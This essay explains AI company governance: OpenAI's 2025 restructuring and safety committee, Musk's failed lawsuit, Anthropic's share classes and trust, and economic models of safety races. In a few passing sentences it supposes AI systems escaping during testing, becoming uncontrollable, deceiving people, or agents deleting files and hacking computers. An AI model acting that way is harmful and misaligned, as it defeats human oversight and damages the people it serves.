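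The Foundation holds 26% of the Group's shares but still chooses its entire board, because it holds a special class of stock, Class N, with the sole right to appoint directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can the other shareholders. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a follow-up by some of those behind the open letter, explains that shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote but can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

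If each share carries one vote, the two-thirds requirement is hard to meet. If the Foundation opposed a removal, investors would need the votes of nine out of ten of the remaining shares, which make up 74% of the total. Microsoft could then block the removal by also voting against it. If later share sales cut the Foundation's holding to 15%, investors would need fewer than eight in ten of the other shares. Even if the removal succeeded, the Foundation would name the replacement.

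The most important conditions concern safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) allows the Group's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make safety and security decisions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot sit on the Group's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

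This is a real authority to halt, and few other companies have written one down so plainly, but its scope is less clear. The agreement explicitly mentions halting a release, but not halting a training run or the use of a model inside the company. The committee also oversees safety practices in "model development" and can require "mitigation measures", and these powers might cover both cases. A board resolution from September 2024 defines the committee's powers more fully, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal. The conditions do not require the committee to practise a halt or publish its decisions, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the authority has been used or tested.

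The attorneys general also gave themselves a continuing role. The Group's senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and the Group must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Notice is weaker than a veto, since an attorney general who disagreed would probably have to go to court. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions of this kind, which do not include decisions to release a model.

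The table sets the result beside the two alternatives, drawing mostly on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | The whole business | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints directors and can veto on safety and security |
| Mission against profit | Mission always first | Directors balance the two at best | Mission alone on safety and security, balance elsewhere |
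| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Shares reportedly worth $30 billion | 26%, plus the warrant |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | No special rule | No special rule |
| Promise to stop and assist a rival | In the Charter | Not mentioned | In the Charter, but not in the certificate of incorporation |

### Did the new structure weaken the mission?

The open letter of April 2025 opposed the first plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control. Its signatories argued that OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it, so control over one of the world's leading AI companies is the most valuable thing the charity could own, and no sum of money could make up for losing it. They added that the public would lose the protection of attorneys general, who can sue the directors of a charity that betrays its purpose. A public benefit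 corporation leaves such suits to its shareholders, who mostly want higher returns.

The final deal met part of this objection, and Not For Private Gain called it a substantial improvement. The campaign still considers the deal contrary to the charitable mission, partly because of who sits on the boards. OpenAI lists eight directors of the Foundation, including Altman, and placed all of them except Kolter on the Group's board as well. The conditions gave a second director until October 2026 to leave the Group's board. Directors who sit on both boards must pursue only the mission when they meet as the Foundation, but balance it against profit when they meet as the Group, except on safety. If they are loyal to the Group in practice, the Group is in effect overseeing itself. The attorneys general responded to this conflict with annual training in fiduciary duties, which seems a small remedy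 for such a large problem.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen goes further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that the nonprofit ever imposed its values on the business. November 2023 is arguably a counterexample, since the board did try to impose its judgment by firing Sam Altman. But he returned as CEO within days, so the episode hardly weakens Weissman's case.

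Safety and security also cover only some of the decisions where profit and the mission can conflict. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example. OpenAI's directors may weigh shareholders' returns when they decide which AI laws to support or oppose, and those laws will shape how safely the whole industry behaves.

The loss of the caps is harder to judge. Let *V* be the total value that all of OpenAI's owners eventually receive, and *C* the most that the old caps would have allowed investors and employees. Leaving aside the nonprofit's own small stake, the old structure gave it nothing until *V* reached *C*, and *V* − *C* after that. The new structure gives it 0.26*V*, before the warrant and any dilution. The old terms were better for the nonprofit when

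*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*, that is, when *V* is more than about 1.35*C*.

OpenAI has not published the caps, so *C* is unknown. Suppose it were $1 trillion. If OpenAI's owners received $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have got almost nothing under the caps, but would get $260 billion under the new structure. If they received $5 trillion, it would have got $4 trillion under the caps, but would get $1.3 trillion under the new structure. The nonprofit therefore gains from the change if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, and loses if AGI brings the extraordinary fortune the caps were designed for. The warrant may make up some of that loss, but OpenAI has not disclosed its value. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

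The warrant also rewards the Foundation for very fast growth, which is awkward because the Foundation's own committee has to decide whether to hold back a profitable model.

OpenAI's defence rests mainly on competition, as its lawyers explained in May 2025 in reply to a similar petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. They argue that developing AGI costs far more than donors will give, and that rivals with no charitable mission are spending tens of billions of dollars a year. If OpenAI cannot raise money on terms that investors understand, they say, it will fall behind and AGI will belong to companies that owe the public nothing. They also say the nonprofit is giving nothing up, since it can replace the Group's directors at any time and now has the means to become one of the best-funded charities in history. OpenAI describes the resulting structure as "the strongest representation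 of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

That description is plausible if OpenAI is compared with an ordinary technology company. The argument from competition is also a sincere enough account of why investors hesitated. But it sets no limit on how far OpenAI can loosen its safeguards. OpenAI used it in 2019 to justify taking investors' money with a cap on their returns, and again in 2025 to justify removing the cap. Competition will presumably be just as fierce when investors next find a safeguard inconvenient. And if the mission is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it, then staying in the lead is only one way to serve it, as OpenAI acknowledged when it promised to stop competing and assist a rival.

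### Musk's lawsuit and the delayed listing

Musk had left OpenAI and founded a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case on May 18.

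Musk lost his suit against OpenAI because of a three-year time limit. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026) or, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, on whether Microsoft had helped. Musk told his followers that the verdict was a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported. OpenAI's lawyers treated the suit as a competitor's tactic, and Musk did have a great deal to gain. But even a co-founder with almost unlimited money for lawyers could not get a ruling on whether the company had kept its founding promise. Members of the public, on whose behalf OpenAI made that promise, have to rely on the attorneys general. These officials do sometimes go to court, as when California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in.

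A stock market listing may soon test the structure again. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, telling Fortune that OpenAI first had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He has since said that the window for a listing is now 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). As of December 2026 OpenAI remains private, with the structure it adopted in October 2025.

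A listing would also make it far easier for stockholders to sue the Group's directors over how they balance profit and purpose. Delaware requires stockholders who bring such a suit to own 2% of the shares, worth about $10 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation, but after a listing $2 million worth would be enough. Some of the stockholders newly able to sue might do so to defend the mission, but people usually buy shares for the return.

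### Lessons for other charters

OpenAI's experience suggests that a charter can give a board legal authority without securing the cooperation the board needs to use it. Directors who want to stop a frontier developer need a new chief executive who will carry out the decision, staff who will accept it, and suppliers who will not help employees get around it. They have to arrange most of this before a crisis, because once it begins they will have days at most. Any developer whose researchers could find work at a rival within a week has the same weakness, whatever its charter says.

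The case also shows that a charter can be weakened without anyone breaking it. OpenAI's board and investors changed the terms lawfully, each time for money. Safeguards that cost investors nothing will probably last, but the ones that matter when AGI becomes valuable, such as the caps, do cost them money.

Other parts of the story may not recur. Few companies have a chief executive with so much influence over their staff, or a partner with the money and computers to hire nearly all of them over a weekend. A board that explained its decision might also have fared better.

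The attorneys general's role was also specific to OpenAI, and it is the most encouraging part of this history. They preserved the nonprofit's control without going to trial and obtained a written power to halt releases, which the company's first plan had not included. They could do this because OpenAI began as a charity and still held charitable assets. State officials have no such basis for intervening with a developer that began as a public benefit corporation, so enforcing its public purpose is left largely to its stockholders.

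## How does Anthropic's trust work, and who can overrule it?

Anthropic relies on outside trustees, rather than state attorneys general, to guard its mission. These trustees make up the Long-Term Benefit Trust and elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. The company has also had public shareholders since its initial public offering, which closed on November 20, 2026, after investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026).

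*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who at Anthropic can say no when profit and the mission conflict. Investors acting alone almost certainly can't overrule the trustees, but the founders can if enough of Anthropic's employees side with them.

### Five classes of shares

An ordinary share combines a claim on a company's profits with a vote. Anthropic separated the two and created five classes of shares, which it describes on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus.

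| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, and 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
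| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including electing the three directors the trust does not choose. Even if every Class A share went against the founders, they would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which widens their actual margin. Anthropic warns buyers in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

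Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. But founders usually keep control through shares that carry extra votes, and they lose it as they sell those shares or give them away. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they will keep the same 50.1% of the vote afterwards. Each would have about 48 million shares left, worth about $4 billion at the offer price, so they would still have a reason to care about profit.

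Public shareholders can win a vote against founders only when the founders are divided. If no majority of the seven agrees on how to vote their share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders support a candidate for the board, three oppose her and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 70% to 30% against her, the founders' share splits the same way and she loses.

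The founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the three directors alone. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so investors could replace only some of the directors in any year. The trust's share has no end date, and the trustees would hold the most power in the company once the founders' share is gone.

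### The trustees and the checks on them

The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made a career in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, an earlier trustee who did, left in April 2024 for the US government's AI safety institute. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That matters because the trustees may have to judge technical evidence that the company's own researchers dispute.

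Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). They may not directly hold Anthropic stock, though they can presumably own index funds, which may soon include a company this large. These rules give trustees a good deal of independence from investors, but they also mean that trustees answer mainly to one another, and the other people affected by Anthropic's decisions have no vote on who becomes a trustee.

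Anthropic has several checks on the trustees. One is that they must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before making new appointments. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects such a committee to be independent of management, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because an independent trust has power over its board, and it has used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee that deals with the trust.

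One of the trust's four board seats needs an additional approval. The trust's majority depends on that approval, because the trustees need all four directors to outvote the three whom the founders choose.

Employees provide the last check. A committee of the board can refuse certain appointments or removals and send them to an employee vote. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees overruled their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic has given its own staff a formal way to take part. Anthropic's employees know its models better than any outsider, and some joined because they worry about AI. But many of them own stock, and they work for one of the parties to the dispute.

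The trustees' positive powers are narrow. Their share carries no vote on general matters, so they cannot vote on a release or a budget. They advise the board and management on critical decisions, as Anthropic noted when Bernanke joined. Theo Francis of The Wall Street Journal went further in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describing the trust as able to block important decisions. The company's certificate of incorporation, as it stood in early October, gave the trust a less direct check. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer loops, explains that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then try to prevent the action through the directors they had elected.

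OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model release itself. Anthropic's trustees have no clear authority to do so, though they have considerable influence over who makes that decision.

### The old fear of a shareholder override

Anthropic originally said it created the trust because public benefit status did not go far enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that this status doesn't make directors accountable to anyone except stockholders. The trust was meant to provide the missing accountability "at key junctures", when the consequences would reach far beyond the company.

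*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a special class of shares that gave the trustees the right to choose a growing number of directors, which was to reach a majority in stages. Because the arrangement was new, Anthropic also included a "failsafe" that allowed large enough supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic did not publish the size of those supermajorities, and critics objected. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post, criticized the omission. If the threshold were two-thirds, a few large investors such as Amazon and Google might reach it with a little help from others. The trustees would then have power only as long as they did nothing that investors seriously disliked. They might also anticipate being overruled and never use their power, in which case outsiders would see no conflict.

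Another clause let long-standing stockholders enforce the trust's terms. Some critics worried about this too, but the clause seems to be ordinary in Delaware and to matter only if trustees break their own rules.

The flotation addressed much of the criticism. Amazon and Google, with 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock by Zinner's account, hold Class N shares and have no general vote. All Class A holders together have less than half the votes. So even if a supermajority of the general vote could still change the trust, investors would need the founders' votes to reach one. In October, loops also found no provision in the certificate that let shareholders override the trust. Anthropic needed the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes to convert the trust's share into an ordinary one.

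A separate document, the trust agreement, governs the trustees. As of early October, Anthropic had published neither this agreement nor a "voting agreement" to which the trust seems to be a party. loops presumed that the trust agreement still gave a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the trust, and thought that the voting agreement might require the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. Four days before the filing, Francis also reported that the trust operated under undisclosed terms.

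The filing showed that Anthropic's founders and their staff can overrule the trustees. Critics had imagined Amazon and Google doing so. The arrangement is a great improvement for anyone who mainly fears investors, but it may be worse than an investor supermajority if the founders themselves misjudge a model, because Anthropic's leaders could organise a vote of their own employees much faster than anyone could organise thousands of shareholders.

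The terms can still change. Anthropic wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and has planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone who is not bound by the mission. Directors would then still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these impose the same weak duty that Anthropic considered insufficient when it created the trust.

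### When the trustees want a delay

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that would earn billions of dollars. The trustees think it is too dangerous to release, and the founders disagree.

1. *The trustees advise the company to wait.* Nobody has to follow the advice, so the founders prevail. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can go ahead.
2. *The trustees turn to the four directors they elected.* The founders' 50.1% counts only in shareholder votes, and the board runs the company. If all four directors vote for a delay, the trust prevails by four votes to three. But directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, not to the trustees who chose them, and one of the four might sincerely believe that the model is safe. The founders then win by the same margin.
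3. *The trustees remove that director and elect another.* Anthropic's filing gives the trust this authority "generally", a word that leaves room for the exceptions. If none applies, the trust wins back its majority. If the disputed seat is the one that needs an additional approval, or if the committee refuses the change and employees support the refusal, the founders prevail.
4. *The new majority orders a delay, and Amodei resists.* The board can dismiss him. The dismissal would not cost the founders their special share, which lasts as long as three of them stay in the holding company. From here the formal rules matter less than whether the staff stay, and OpenAI's board lost at exactly this point.

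The trust can therefore win, but it needs four willing directors or a workforce that won't side with the founders. It also needs time, because a company can release a model in an afternoon, and the right to replace a director does not pause the release while the trustees look for a replacement. Unless the board has already voted to wait, the model could reach customers before the new director attends a meeting. Anthropic could withdraw the model later, since it runs on the company's own servers or its partners', but by then customers would depend on it.

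A vacancy can also determine the outcome. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, which left the board with three trust directors and three others. The certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Because the trustees had not filled their seat, the founders would probably have won a dispute that autumn at the second step, without asking the employees.

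### When the founders want a delay

Now suppose the founders want to hold a model back for six months. Investors object, because a rival is about to release something similar.

The founders can delay a model's release because investors have no vote on when it happens. If investors try to replace the directors, the founders have enough votes to defeat them. If the founders are split, investors could win the three seats filled by the general vote, but the trust's four directors would still be a majority. Those four are the only directors who could force a release over the founders' objection. Forcing a release would be a strange use of a trust created to protect humanity, but it could make sense if the founders were waiting for commercial or personal reasons.

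Investors could sue if they held $2 million of stock, which is only about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. Plenty of funds will own that many. But a delay for safety reasons would easily meet Delaware's lenient standard for such decisions. Investors would also have to explain why they bought shares after the prospectus warned them about the structure.

A takeover would not help them either. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Twitter's directors might have distrusted Musk as an owner, but he offered so much that refusing would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation can take other considerations into account. A bidder for Anthropic would also need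 the founders' support.

So investors lose at every formal step, but they can still have leverage through their money and, in some cases, their contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from documents attached to the IPO filing, that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose financing if a safety delay made it miss a target, even if nobody had voted against the delay. Zinner adds that other suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but stresses that this doesn't show anyone has used those rights to apply pressure.

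Anthropic looks able to afford a six-month delay now. Its contracts committed it to paying about $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. By Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand before the flotation, and it expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale of shares. Together that is about three and a half times the year's commitments. OpenAI's board had nothing like these reserves in 2023. But Anthropic's longer-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and it can't pay those without continued growth, so it might not be able to afford the same delay in 2029.

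The structure gives founders who want to be careful excellent protection from investors, but it gives the public much less protection if the founders are not careful enough. If the founders and trustees both want to release a model, nobody else inside the structure can stop them. In practice, Anthropic's caution depends mostly on its seven founders, as long as at least three of them stay.

### What governance scholars make of it

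Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School object to the arrangement itself in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They object that OpenAI and Anthropic each raise billions from people who want a profit, then let "self-appointed" individuals decide how much of it to sacrifice. They find only one earlier use of such guardians, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the deal left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several US states sold their Unilever investments in protest, and Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there, so the guardians had hurt investors without stopping the sales.

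One case is weak evidence, and the comparison is weakest on the most important point, whether owners can get around the guardians. Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and could bypass its board by selling part of the business. Anthropic's public shareholders don't hold a majority of any voting stock, so they can't do the same. The other half of the warning applies better. Guardians who choose their own successors can be wrong for a long time before anyone can correct them, and they may do harm despite good intentions.

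Fried also doubted that investors would put up with it. He told Fortune in June 2026 that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change their agreement. Anthropic's IPO is evidence against the general fear that investors will reject such structures. Investors put about $81 billion into the main offering, before the underwriters bought extra shares, even though they knew they would have almost no say. The stock finished at $88.91, above the offer price, on the Friday the sale closed. But Anthropic was growing quickly and had never asked investors to give up much, so while the sale shows that they will accept the structure, it doesn't yet show that they will accept its use.

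Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard Law School, studies unequal voting rights and companies that promise to serve more than their shareholders. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), he and the host discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Anthropic's share classes meet only part of this durability test, because they keep investors from voting the commitment away but don't stop the founders from slowly changing their minds as the sums of money grow.

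Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press (AP) that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She also said that competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, might lead companies to rethink their guardrails. Experts told the AP that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), for example, the company assessed its own progress towards five goals it had chosen, ranging from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The trustees contribute a closing commentary, which is better than nothing, but they are part of the structure whose success is in question.

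Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery", and one piece of it, METR's access to the company, already exists. loops makes a smaller request, that Anthropic publish the trust and voting agreements in full. It is hard to see what the public would lose by that, since the agreements don't describe how to build a model and so contain none of the technical detail that Anthropic cites when it redacts METR's findings.

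### Anthropic's defence, and its warning to investors

Anthropic defends the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quoted Dario Amodei as saying at the Nasdaq ceremony that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. There is a reasonable argument for this control: the founders understand the technology, and they started the company because of its risks. An ordinary board, elected by investors who can sell their shares at any time, would know less and have more reason to hurry. If the founders do go wrong, the trust at least has a way to gain a board majority, which public shareholders at a conventional founder-controlled company lack.

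The defence relies on the founders' character, but a governance structure is supposed to work even when character fails. The founders may deserve people's trust today, but the same rules would protect them if they came to believe that every delay helps a less careful rival. People who sincerely believe in their mission are perhaps more likely than cynics to reason that way.

An investor who loses money because Anthropic holds back a model will find it hard to claim they weren't warned. Anthropic told buyers of the stock on the first page of the prospectus that it must balance their returns against its public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit. The prospectus also has a separate section on the risks of the governance structure, and elsewhere it mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

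A duty to balance is still weaker than OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety and security decisions. Anthropic's directors may put safety first, but they may also decide, carefully and in good faith, that money matters more in a particular case. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Nobody will know until Anthropic misses one, and the answer matters at least as much to everyone else as it does to investors.

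Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up to avoid it, to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. That may just be how lawyers usually write prospectuses. His other point is more worrying. By his reading, Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI, tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

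## Can one careful company make the whole field safer?

Even if a charter works as its designers hoped and the company never releases a dangerous model, whatever that costs its investors, its rivals can still release one. The public is therefore safer only if the company's restraint changes what its rivals do, and the economist Joshua Gans has argued that it won't.

### Gans's model

*Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025) makes assumptions that are almost as favorable as possible to a careful company. It assumes that the risks of AGI are real, that a safe version is possible, and that some funders will pay for it even though other investments would earn them more. In a blog post on the model, *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, Gans adds that the safe version is cheap to make.

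There are two developers. A socially minded entity, called the nonprofit here for short, wants as little unrestricted AGI in use as possible, but has to break even. A for-profit firm wants profit. Some users will pay extra for an unrestricted product and others don't care. Events run roughly in this order:

1. Both developers race to build AGI, and the one with more to gain from winning spends more.
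2. The loser decides whether to pay for its own AGI anyway.
3. Each developer with AGI decides what to sell and at what price. The nonprofit sells only a safe version.
4. Users choose.

A firm with no competitor would sell both a safe version and an unrestricted one. It could then charge a high price to users who want the unrestricted product and a low price to everyone else, as airlines do with business and economy seats. If the nonprofit already sells a safe version, the firm makes more money by selling only the unrestricted one.

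The outcome depends on four quantities. Gans describes them in words, and the symbols and the numbers that follow are added here as an illustration. Let *M* be what the firm earns alone, selling both versions, and *S* the most the nonprofit can earn alone, selling only the safe version. Let *D* be what the firm earns in competition with the nonprofit, and *F* the cost of developing AGI.

- *M* > *S*: the firm has more to gain from winning the race, so it will probably win.
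- *D* < *F*: if the nonprofit wins anyway, the firm stays out, because its sales would not repay the cost of development. This is the only case in which the nonprofit pre-empts unrestricted AGI.
- *D* > *F*: the firm enters even if it loses the race, and the nonprofit has to compete with it.

Suppose there are 100 million users, each willing to pay $4 for a safe product. For an unrestricted one, 30 million would pay $10, 50 million would pay $6, and the remaining 20 million would still pay $4. When the two compete, the nonprofit sets its price first and needs $40 million to stay open.

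| Who sells | Price of safe version | Price of unrestricted version | Users of unrestricted version | Firm's revenue | Nonprofit's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm alone | $4 | $10 | 30 million | $580 million | None |
| Nonprofit alone | $4 | Not sold | None | None | $400 million |
| Both, and the nonprofit covers its costs | $2 | $4 | 80 million | $320 million | $40 million |
| Both, and the nonprofit gives its product away | Free | $6 | 30 million | $180 million | None |
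| Both, and the nonprofit pays people to use its product | Minus $6 | Free | None | None | Minus $600 million |

In the third row, competition makes matters worse. A firm on its own keeps the price of unrestricted AGI at $10, because a cut to $6 would mostly draw the middle group away from the firm's own safe product, for which they already pay $4. Once the nonprofit sells the safe product instead, the firm has no safe-product sales to lose, so it cuts its price and 50 million more people use unrestricted AGI. The size of this increase depends on the invented numbers, and with a smaller middle group there might be no increase. But unless the nonprofit pays people to use its product, unrestricted use never falls below the 30 million people the firm would have served alone.

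The last row shows the only way to displace an unrestricted product that already exists. In the first version of the paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?* (2023), Gans argued that the socially minded entity would have "neither the incentive nor ability" to do this. In the published version, Gans allows that it could, at a "prohibitive financial cost".

Pre-emption fails for a different reason. In the example, *D* is $320 million. If AGI costs less than that to develop, the firm will enter the market no matter who develops it first, so a nonprofit that foresees this does better not to try to be first. If AGI costs between $320 million and $580 million, a nonprofit that developed it first would keep the firm out. But the firm could justify spending up to $580 million to prevent that, while the nonprofit could recover at most $400 million from users. Donors would have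 to add $180 million just to match the firm, and the real sums are thousands of times larger. Gans concludes that lasting safety probably requires a global project run by governments.

### Where the assumptions might fail

The record since 2023 is consistent with Gans's model. Two companies founded with a social mission lead the field, but neither behaves like the nonprofit in the model. OpenAI removed the caps on its investors' returns to stay in the lead, and Anthropic sells as much as it can. Both need investors' money, which is the constraint Gans described.

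A more serious limitation is that Gans measures harm by how many people use unrestricted products, which leaves out AI systems that escape during testing. A company can prevent some of that harm by being careful with its own models, though it can't protect anyone from a rival's.

The model also leaves out several ways careful practice could spread, such as imitation by rivals. *To regulate or not* (2019), an older model of an AI race, shows why imitation is difficult. It assumes that developers who act safely pay a cost *c*, while those who ignore safety pay nothing and move *s* times as fast, where *s* is greater than 1. If developers copy whoever is ahead, they will copy the careless ones, unless carelessness is likely to ruin the careless ones first. In that older model, only the careless developer bears the risk, but a real catastrophe would harm careful developers too. So imitation probably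 works best for practices that cost little or also improve the product, such as a better way to find out why a model misbehaves.

A careful company may make the race more dangerous by joining it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed, according to a UChicago Harris summary. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects to lose on average by doing so. A founder who starts a laboratory because the existing ones are reckless therefore makes the field safer only if the laboratory does enough good to outweigh the extra pressure it puts on other firms to favor speed.

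Regulation changes the result far more. In the example, the nonprofit needed $600 million to displace the unrestricted product. Suppose a law instead made the firm pay a little over $6 for each user of that product, to cover the harm it does to others. The firm, selling alone, would earn more by offering only the safe version, without any donation. A careful company could still help a great deal, because legislators are more willing to require something when a company already sells it.

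Customers could have a similar effect. If every user in the example came to value the safe version as highly as the unrestricted one, the firm would gain nothing by offering the latter. This is quite plausible for banks and hospitals, which don't want an AI agent that deletes their files or breaks into someone else's computers. It is much less plausible where the harm falls on strangers, because a customer who wants help with a cyberattack regards the safeguards as a defect.

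### Why company governance is not enough

Gans assumes that the careful company stays careful, but Roberto Tallarita doubts that it will. He wrote *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) just after the OpenAI crisis. According to Board Agenda's summary of the article, he expects unusual governance structures to struggle against what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", the tendency of a company with a social purpose to slide towards profit. He wrote that a design that prevents the drift may be possible, but "no corporate planner has come up with one".

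His practical advice goes further than the usual call for independent directors. A company that is serious about its purpose has to limit the power of its executives as well as its investors. Its directors also need a positive reason to pursue the social goal, since a director with no ties to anyone may do nothing. He wants boards with more "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see the risks differently from the people who build the systems. He suspects that the board that fired Sam Altman had too many AI experts. He thinks the best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable.

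Tallarita argues that good company governance can help during a transition but can't replace public governance of catastrophic risks in the long run. If an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for the board to shut it down. Gans adds that a board can shut down only its own company's systems, a limit that holds even if no company ever drifts from its purpose.

### Amodei's plan to slow down together

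In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. It gathered tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Dario Amodei still thinks a pause then would have made little sense, because nobody had a good plan for using the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

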